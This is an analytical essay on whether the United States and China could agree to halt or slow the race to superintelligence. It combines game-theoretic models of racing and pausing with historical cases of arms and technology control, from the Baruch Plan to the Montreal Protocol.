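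These are good reasons to dislike a race, but they create a trust dilemma only if the danger to a country that builds superintelligence alone outweighs what it would gain by winning. Some of the dangers come from racing and not from superintelligence itself. A country that cheated while its rival held back could take longer over safety, and it would not face an attack if it kept the project secret. Katzke and Futerman argue that if the dangers are more than negligible, both countries would prefer that neither built superintelligence, and infer that each would hold back if it expected the other to. This doesn't follow, because the players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint, yet each does better by defecting.

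Fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. In one example, an American government thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, so building it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than extinction. The government therefore builds, but an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would reverse its decision.

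Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to change the payoffs. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Then they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead might not bring domination. A country slightly behind might still be able to defend itself, steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Racing alone now has the same value as mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

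With these numbers, holding back is only as good as racing if the rival holds back, and worse if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. They rely on something further to make restraint the better choice, such as extra benefits from cooperation or a credible threat to disrupt a rival's project. They also point out that a country that races may lead its rival to race too, by convincing it that restraint is hopeless.

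### How much danger would be enough

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) gives an exact condition for when the contest changes from one kind of dilemma to the other. In its model, two identical countries each develop AGI either at a normal pace or faster, with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If either speeds up, both lose c when AGI arrives.

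Speeding up against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and the prize for doing so is A − B. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, which has the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma, if c is larger. Suppose, for example, that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and the slower country still wins a quarter of the time. The temptation to speed up is then 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries race even though both would be better off going slowly. If it is 3, neither has a reason to speed up first.

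Once one country speeds up, though, the other should follow no matter how large c is. The first country's haste already exposes both to the cost, so the second can improve its own chances without adding to the danger. This follows from a simplifying assumption that Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. If two hasty projects were more dangerous than one, a frightened country might have reason not to follow.

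They also consider a race that runs over many rounds, each with a probability p that AGI does not arrive. Countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If each country sets its pace for the whole race, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R − F

where R is what a country earns per round when both go at the normal pace, and F is what it earns by speeding up alone. In the example with c = 1, the term in square brackets is 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, R must exceed F by only 0.11. If the chance is 50 per cent, R must exceed F by 1. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches.

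It is harder still if faster development earns more in the meantime, as investors in AI companies clearly expect. R is then smaller than F, and the shared cost would have to be large enough to make up the difference. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, finds that risks that build up over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

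Both choices in RAND's main model lead to AGI, so restraint there means a more careful pace, closer to a slowdown than a halt.

### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues include a moratorium directly. Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and five quantities determine which choice is better:

- **Capability gap (Δ).** The leader's head start in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means parity.
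- **Winner's advantage (W).** How much the loser suffers from losing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- **Cost of lost control (C).** How bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, measured against the value of a safe win.
- **Uncertainty (σ).** How unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is high, a head start guarantees less.
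- **Safety level (s).** The chance that the winner keeps control of its system. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe that they base on surveys of AI researchers.

Two further numbers follow from these. The leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the boost that a racing state gets against one that pauses is

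B = (1 − s)/σ.

The leader will join a mutual pause if C is at least

W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

and the laggard will join if C is at least

W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1.

The leader will pause even while the laggard races if C is at least

sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

and the laggard will pause even while the leader races if C is at least

sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1.

Take two equal states with W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, so that P = 0.5 and B = 1.5. In a mutual pause, each has an even chance of a prize worth 1, so each expects 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 81.8 per cent, but takes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. Its expected payoff is

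0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

which falls below 0.5 when C is above about 1.59. Beyond that point, neither state would break a mutual pause.

Pausing alone is much less attractive. The racing state then wins 81.8 per cent of the time, so the total risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent, while the pausing state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent. Pausing alone is rational only if C is above about 8.86, meaning that the gap between defeat and losing control is nearly nine times the gap between victory and defeat.

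These thresholds separate what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds:

1. **Preemption.** Both states race, and that is the only stable outcome. In the example, this happens when C is below 1.59.
2. **Trust.** A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the result depends on what each state expects of the other. In the example, C is between 1.59 and 8.86.
3. **Safe Harmony.** Both states pause, and that is the only stable outcome. In the example, C is above 8.86.
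4. **Subversion.** The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This requires a large enough capability gap, so it can't happen at parity.

The next table gives the lowest C at which each state would pause under different conditions, with s = 0.85 throughout.

| Conditions | Leader joins a mutual pause | Laggard joins a mutual pause | Leader pauses alone | Laggard pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
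| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| No gap, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 5.91 | 5.91 |
| No gap, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Gap of 0.1, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| Gap of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any C | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

A pause is easier when the winner would gain less of an advantage, because losing would do less harm. More uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because a state that cuts corners on safety is less sure of winning. A government might therefore do as much to bring about a halt by persuading its rival that defeat would be tolerable as by spreading alarm about the technology.

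A capability gap can both help and hinder a pause. With a gap of 0.1, the leader will join a mutual pause if C is above 0.39, but the laggard will join only if C is above 2.79, because a pause would preserve its disadvantage. But the gap also lowers the threshold at which the leader will pause alone, from 8.86 at parity to 4.31. The laggard then prefers to pause as well, so a leader that is frightened enough can get the laggard to pause by stopping first. If the gap is 0.2 and C is between 1.35 and 3.56, however, the laggard would use the leader's pause to overtake it.

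Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Each state chooses only once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds, though the loser might go on to build a superintelligence too. They treat each country as a single rational actor, but a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than about the country's long-term interest. They also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more competitors.

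### From a pause to a ban

In the Roussel model, if both states pause, they delay superintelligence only until they can make it safe, and then one of them builds it and wins. The result therefore supports a temporary halt, or a prohibition that ends when scientists know how to keep control. It does not show that a permanent ban would serve either state's interest.

A simple extension, which is not in their paper, covers a lasting ban. Suppose the ban is worth v to each state, on the same scale where a safe win is worth 1, and that a state that cheats alone is sure to win. The cheat keeps control with probability s, so it expects s − (1 − s)C. Each state will keep the ban if v is at least that much, which means

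C ≥ (s − v)/(1 − s).

With s = 0.85 and v = 0.5, the states will keep the ban only if C is at least 2.33, compared with 1.59 for the temporary pause at parity. If the ban is worth only 0.2, C must be at least 4.33. If it is worth 0.85 or more, the states will keep it even if losing control is no worse than defeat.

Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of racing may therefore be about v. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive and stay independent. Such a state has most of what it wants under a ban, so v is close to 1 and even a modest danger will deter it from cheating. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals, or expected superintelligence to cure its citizens' diseases, would put v much lower.

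The leader and the laggard would also disagree about which agreement to sign. With a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning after a mutual pause and the laggard has a 12 per cent chance. If winning is worth 1 (W = 1) and a permanent ban is worth 0.5 to each side, the leader would prefer the pause and the laggard the ban. American negotiators might therefore insist on an end date that their Chinese counterparts would have good reason to refuse.

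### Slowing down without stopping

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study restraint short of a halt. They model two profit-maximising firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1 and change speed at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm's AI advances beyond what safety research and institutions can handle, it creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

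The firms can avoid the risk by pacing, which means developing at speed g and staying level with safety. Whether they do depends on three quantities. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The third is the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh define it as the constant rate of disaster that would make a race as costly as the real, changing risk does. They compare it with two cutoffs:

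(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the first cutoff, racing is so profitable that the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Above the second, a race is too dangerous to be stable, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two cutoffs, both pacing and racing are stable, as in a trust dilemma.

In their example, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For two firms level with each other and with safety, permanent pacing is worth 0.40 in units of initial profit and permanent racing is worth 0.345, so each would prefer that both paced. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too, and both firms can get stuck racing despite that preference.

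Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rose to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.9, only pacing would then be stable, because a firm could move almost as fast by pacing as by racing. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at the same rate whether or not the firms slow down. Supporters of racing reject this assumption because they think safety research needs the most advanced models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers get half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

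Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's rival can see a new model only after a delay of L. The firm can race for that long before the rival responds, and it keeps the lead of L(1 − g) it has built up by then. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. A racing firm would gain a lead of about 0.3 in that time. Between the cutoffs, pacing therefore depends on how quickly each side can detect what the other is building. Above the second cutoff, the hazard is high enough that firms can sustain pacing however long the delay.

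These results may not carry over directly to governments. The firms count a disaster only as lost profit, and a government that also cared about its citizens' lives would have more reason to slow down. But a government might fear conquest if it fell behind, not just the loss of customers that a firm faces, and that would give it more reason to race. Pacing also requires the leader to wait until the follower catches up, a concession that Friedman expects Washington to reject in Plan A. In the model, the leader accepts it because the alternative is an endless and dangerous race.

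### How large is the American lead?

Several of these results depend on how far ahead the United States is. Scher and colleagues estimate the lead at about six months, but that figure can't be put directly into the Roussel model because the model's gap has no units of time.

In the model, racing while the other state pauses is worth 1 − s, or 0.15, on the same scale as the gap. If the leader's head start were exactly 0.15, a laggard that raced during the pause would have an even chance of winning. The American lead therefore matters mainly in relation to what China could gain by cheating. The longer a halt lasts, the more the two countries resemble equals and the less Washington can rely on its lead. A six-month lead protects well during a three-month pause but very little during a ten-year halt, which would give a secret project time to overtake.

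The gap is also hard to observe. Public models can lag behind the ones that companies use internally, so comparing released products may overstate or understate the gap. It can also shrink quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies currently could not prevent a determined state from stealing a model. A company can also train its own model on a rival model's answers.

Roussel and colleagues suspect that a pause would be more stable if neither state knew how far ahead or behind it was. A country that doesn't know its rank may hesitate to race because it can't be confident of winning. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding, which concerns uncertainty about whether a rival has started a new project. Countries have more reason to start projects they can conceal. An agreement would ideally expose forbidden work while revealing as little as possible about each side's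 other abilities.

Beall (2025) told the US Congress that there are two AI races: a familiar contest for commercial, military and political advantage, and a race to superintelligence, which he described as humanity against time and its own creation. A country could compete hard in the first and still agree to stop the second. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the contest too little to matter. That is plausible for testing and reporting rules, but a halt on large training runs would affect the contest far more.

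It is also uncertain whether China is racing to superintelligence. In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that neither country was in a true race, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and companies were still giving many of their models away. Wu's announcement is evidence that at least one Chinese company has this ambition, but it does not show that the government has a programme to pursue it.

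### When rivals disagree about the risk

The RAND and Roussel models assume that both countries see the same risks. In reality, one may be much more worried than the other. Suppose two equal states face the conditions in the first row of the Roussel table, but one thinks that C is 1 and the other thinks it is 5. The first state's estimate is below 1.59, so it races whatever its rival does. The second would join a mutual pause but isn't worried enough to pause alone, so it races too, and its greater fear doesn't change the outcome.

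If the second state thought that C was 10, it would pause and the first would race. The more worried country would then be at a disadvantage, and its rival would have good reason to encourage its fear while carrying on. A government deeply afraid of superintelligence might therefore hide how afraid it was, which would make it harder for the two states to discover that they both recognised the danger.

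Governments may also disagree about how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. In the Roussel model, a government that puts the risk at 5 per cent instead of 15 will join a mutual pause at parity only if C is at least 2.93. One that puts it at 30 per cent will join if C is at least 0.58. Two governments that agreed on how bad a catastrophe would be could still disagree about joining a pause because one had more confidence in its engineers.

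Agreement between the two governments about the risk would not be enough, since both would race if they thought it was small. The less worried government must be worried enough to hold back when its rival does. At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, C must be above 1.59 for both. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger have been rising since 2023, but they don't estimate C for either government. No poll or official statement gives that number directly, so their model shows what would make a moratorium rational but not how close Washington or Beijing is to wanting one.

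## What earlier attempts to restrain dangerous technology show

Great powers have faced frightening technologies before and have sometimes given them up, so history offers another way to judge whether they would accept a halt to AI. Five questions make the cases easier to compare:

- Did the great powers see a threat to everyone?
- Did they expect to gain from the technology?
- Did they have a substitute for it?
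- Could they check that others complied?
- Did the restraint last?

An anti-AI regime would ask governments to forgo a technology that many of them expect to bring enormous gains and for which they have no full substitute. The closest precedent is the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, made when only the United States had the bomb.

### The plan to give up the bomb

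Scientists suggested joint control of the atomic bomb before anyone had built one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks to avoid an arms race. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly wondered whether Bohr was a security risk. That September, two senior officials in charge of American wartime science, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

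In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal for it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to write a plan. In March they finished the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

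The consultants thought that inspecting national atomic programmes would not be enough, since much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and run every mine, refinery and plant with a military use. Any country that opened its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge its intentions. Countries could still do research and run power stations, using "denatured" fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into weapons.

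They also planned to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that if the authority collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no single country would end up with all of them. Plan A addresses the same fear for AI by having both sides destroy the data centres they built after the deal.

The United States would hand over its information, plants, materials and bombs in stages, with information first and bombs last. The report didn't specify when the country would stop making new bombs, and it set no penalties for cheating. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes it as relying on openness and American-Soviet cooperation instead of punishment. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history, the drafters left out penalties to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

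### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote parts of the plan. Williams (2005), in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, recounts that on 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Under his version, private companies would do much of the mining and refining. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

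Baruch also wanted the first step to be a survey of Soviet uranium and other atomic resources. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn the Soviet secrets, then withdraw and keep its bombs. An AI treaty would have the same flaw if inspectors counted China's chips before any American company stopped training.

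Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order by putting disarmament first. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone had shown that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

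Baruch made the veto the centre of the argument. He wanted a simple majority to decide on penalties, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, while the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto in a Council where American allies outnumbered it. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought the dispute didn't matter, because only war could stop a great power that broke the treaty, and the other signatories could go to war whatever the Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that he had little room to concede the point.

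At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not get past Soviet opposition in the Security Council. The commission remained in existence until 1952. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Could it have worked?

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to produce the failure. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building his own bomb and would not admit foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have stopped. Many American officials were not much keener on an agreement. They wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe, and they expected their monopoly to last for many years. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

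Even sincere negotiators would have had trouble with inspection. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed the location of Soviet plants, at a time when several American generals favoured a preventive war and Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten one. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their survival.

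Historians disagree about how much the details mattered. Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch designed his plan as a propaganda ploy, while others point to vanity, business sympathies and a wish to protect the United States if the Soviet Union reneged. They also disagree about whether the discovery of Soviet atomic spying did much to harden American policy. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that international control clashed with the system of sovereign states itself.

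According to Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it would have cemented American dominance. Fairer terms might have helped if that is right, but not if Stalin would have rejected any terms. The evidence leans towards Stalin rejecting any terms, but historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces papers from Stalin's own files, but most date from the last three months of 1946, when both sides had already taken their positions.

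Zaidi and Dafoe list some circumstances that might have changed the result, all of them unlikely in 1946. They include a Soviet Union content with junior status, fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, leaders who thought much further ahead, and rough equality in both conventional and atomic strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. The United States and China are closer to rough equality in AI today. If Scher and colleagues are right that China is about six months behind, neither side would have to disarm before an armed rival in the way Gromyko demanded. The two countries would still have to solve the problem of inspection, and they have serious quarrels of their own.

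The Baruch Plan is also evidence that radical ideas can win official support. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially proposed to give it up, though on terms that protected the United States if the deal failed. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to a recent and terrible war, public fear of the next one, and scientists with enough prestige to be heard.

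### Keeping the bomb from everyone else

After failing to abolish nuclear weapons, the great powers tried to limit which countries had them, but the prospects looked poor. According to Asterisk's *the puzzle of non proliferation*, Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so. Starting in the 1950s, a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued a bomb of their own, with Sweden, Canada and Australia among the first. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

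The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five countries that tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, and forbids every other member from acquiring any. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. American security guarantees probably did as much as the treaty to keep Germany, Japan and South Korea from building their own weapons.

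Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the contrast with 1946 to the superpowers' interests. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other, neither had much to gain from the bomb spreading further, and both wanted to prevent that spread. The researchers doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect, so a regime can evidently start without two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Much depends on how the countries outside it behave. France had announced that it would act as if it were a member. China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and similar help from one capable country outside a halt to AI could ruin it.

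However, the treaty is a weaker precedent for a halt than its record suggests, because the strongest countries restrained the others and kept the weapon themselves. A similar AI agreement would let the United States and China keep developing advanced AI while denying it to everyone else. That might suit both of them, but it would not address the danger that one of them loses control of its AI.

### Weapons the great powers could spare

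Great powers have given up other weapons completely. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons whatever other countries did. His advisers considered them unreliable in battle and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons, and they didn't want American research to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention, sponsored by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, followed in 1972, but it created no inspectorate.

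The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme soon afterwards, and at its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992, under Boris Yeltsin. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the programme who moved to the United States that year, said he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans were cheating too. So even a sincere renunciation that required real sacrifice failed to reassure the rival, because nobody could check it. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

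The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1993, has inspectors who visit both military sites and commercial chemical plants. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to it. Member states declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of its share in July 2023. Violations have continued on a smaller scale. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, a few months after Russia said it had destroyed its stockpile. Still, the convention is the best example of great powers scrapping a whole category of weapon under foreign inspection. By then, gas had lost most of its military value to them, because modern armies have protective equipment and the great powers had better weapons.

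The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 comes closer to real sacrifice. It abolished a class of modern missiles that both superpowers had recently deployed, and inspectors from each side watched the other destroy them. But the treaty covered only land-based missiles. Both sides kept similar missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, as well as long-range missiles that could reach the same targets.

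The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied this. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of the forbidden type within three weeks. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing would carry a similar risk in the long run, since a third country could become a serious competitor outside the treaty.

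Governments have also banned weapons before anyone had built them, as an anti-AI regime would do with superintelligence. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Neither superpower gave up much, because missiles on the ground were cheaper and more accurate. In 2024, after American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Advance bans leave nothing to dismantle, but the examples we have concern weapons that no signatory badly wanted at the time.

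### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, often called the most successful environmental treaty, restrained a profitable civilian industry, as an anti-AI regime would. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to halve production, before researchers had proved that CFCs caused the hole. They later tightened the limits to a near-total ban, and every UN member state has joined the treaty.

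Governments acted on incomplete evidence, which is encouraging for supporters of a halt, who can't prove their case either. Opponents can point out that the CFC ban cost little. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, came to support international limits as it developed alternatives it could sell. A fund helped poorer countries pay to switch, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join.

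Cheating was also hard to hide because it left a trace in the atmosphere, which a secret AI training run does not. When emissions of one banned CFC began to rise again after 2012, scientists detected the increase and traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions fell after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

For some purposes, narrow AI could substitute for superintelligence, as DuPont's replacement chemicals did for CFCs. A system that predicts protein shapes can help find drugs without being able to plan or persuade. But narrow AI would not give those racing to build superintelligence what they most want from it, a decisive advantage over one another.

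### How the bomb became permanent

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, the 2026 article that builds on Sears's work, offers one explanation of why the world still has nuclear weapons. It identifies two features of the bomb that led governments first to adopt it and then to keep it.

One obstacle to controlling nuclear weapons was early disagreement about the danger. Leading scientists and many politicians thought the bomb endangered humanity and called for international control, or even world government. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, armed forces, alliances and industries had grown up around nuclear weapons and made them hard to remove. Scholars of technology call this timing problem the Collingridge dilemma.

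The bomb also seemed useful. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but would make such a war far worse if deterrence ever failed. Each generation enjoys the benefit and will probably escape the disaster, so most of the expected harm falls on people in other countries and on those not yet born. The article calls this neglect of rare catastrophes the "tragedy of the uncommons". *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) makes a similar argument about why governments keep prioritizing more pressing concerns.

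*On Nuclear Embeddedness and (Ir)Reversibility* (Walker, 2020) describes what has to happen before nuclear weapons become embedded in a country. Factories and bases are built, military plans come to depend on the weapons, and rivals respond in kind. The weapons also become part of the national identity, governments develop a justification for them, and finally other great powers accept them as a fact. Walker thinks that no fully fledged nuclear state has given up its weapons or come close to doing so. South Africa dismantled a handful of warheads around 1990, but in his view it had never gone through the whole process.

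Countries have little time to agree on an effective treaty for a new technology. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that they struggle to cooperate at first because they are uncertain about the technology and have unequal capacities. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then the technology has started to become entrenched, which limits what an agreement can achieve.

Lock-in need not be permanent. The Common Dreams opinion article *not stuck with nuclear weapons* observes that people abandon technologies that stop being useful, without having to disinvent them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a nuclear arsenal as a large system of people, institutions and equipment that a government could deliberately "unmake". Both routes are possible, but no great power has yet given up its nuclear arsenal by either.

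### Does AI follow the same path?

The 2026 article extends its argument to AI only tentatively. It treats climate engineering as the closest match, since spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere could tempt governments to go on emitting greenhouse gases until some disaster stopped the spraying and temperatures soared. AI fits less well because many people see superintelligence as a single dangerous transition, after which humanity is either lost or safe, whereas the risk of nuclear war builds up for as long as the weapons exist.

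The author replies that making AI reliably pursue what people want may be a long and messy process, less like curing polio than like curing all disease. The author adds that a problem engineers solve for one generation of systems may return with the next, in which case the risk would build up over time, as it does with nuclear weapons. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates the temptation to carry on by comparing AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung earns them five times as much money as the last, except for the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is.

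This argument seems right about the models leading up to superintelligence. If investors and armies come to depend on each new model, stopping at the next one will always seem like a large loss. The argument is less convincing about superintelligence itself, because if a system escaped human control soon after its completion, governments would not have decades to come to depend on it.

Walker's account also gives supporters of a halt a better comparison than disarmament, because a halt now would resemble abandoning a weapons programme before completion, which several states have done. AI already has an enormous industrial base, but no army has superintelligence in its war plans and no country has built its identity around having it. The comparison is limited because the countries that gave up nuclear programmes were not leading a race between great powers, and many were protected by an American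 security guarantee.

Those who expect a global regime to succeed stress that bitter rivals have restrained themselves before. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites the SALT agreements of the 1970s, in which the superpowers limited their long-range missiles. It concedes that SALT did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals but argues that it prepared the way for later cuts. SALT is a better precedent for a slowdown than for a halt, since both sides kept adding warheads under its limits. The line of treaties that began with SALT has also ended for now, since New START, the last to cap American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. That month, Fareed Zakaria's *The quiet collapse of global nuclear stability* described the slow collapse of an order that treaties and habits of restraint had kept stable.

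Sceptics think AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while weaponised AI is likely to be neither. It also argues that there is no political appetite for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did not mention. The point about cost applies better to copying and using a finished model than to training the first superintelligence, which for now would need vast, visible data centres.

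Zaidi and Dafoe add several differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments owned the early atomic programmes. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while the accidents people fear from AI can sound fantastic until they happen. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more warheads, but nobody can see a point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. This last difference seems the most serious obstacle to a halt, because the superpowers accepted limits on their arsenals only once more weapons had stopped helping them. But Zaidi and Dafoe also think that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests are less directly opposed, which favours agreement.

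Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with far weaker powers than the authority Baruch proposed, has operated for decades since his plan failed. For AI, this favours red lines or a slowdown, which would satisfy only people who think the danger is not immediate.

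### What six cases can support

The six main cases are too few and too similar to show how likely a new attempt is to succeed. Three concern nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention all date from the six years around the end of the Cold War, when agreement was unusually easy. Most of the six cases are also treaties that governments signed, and proposals that ministries dropped early left nothing to study. Counting successes among the six would therefore make restraint look easier than it is.

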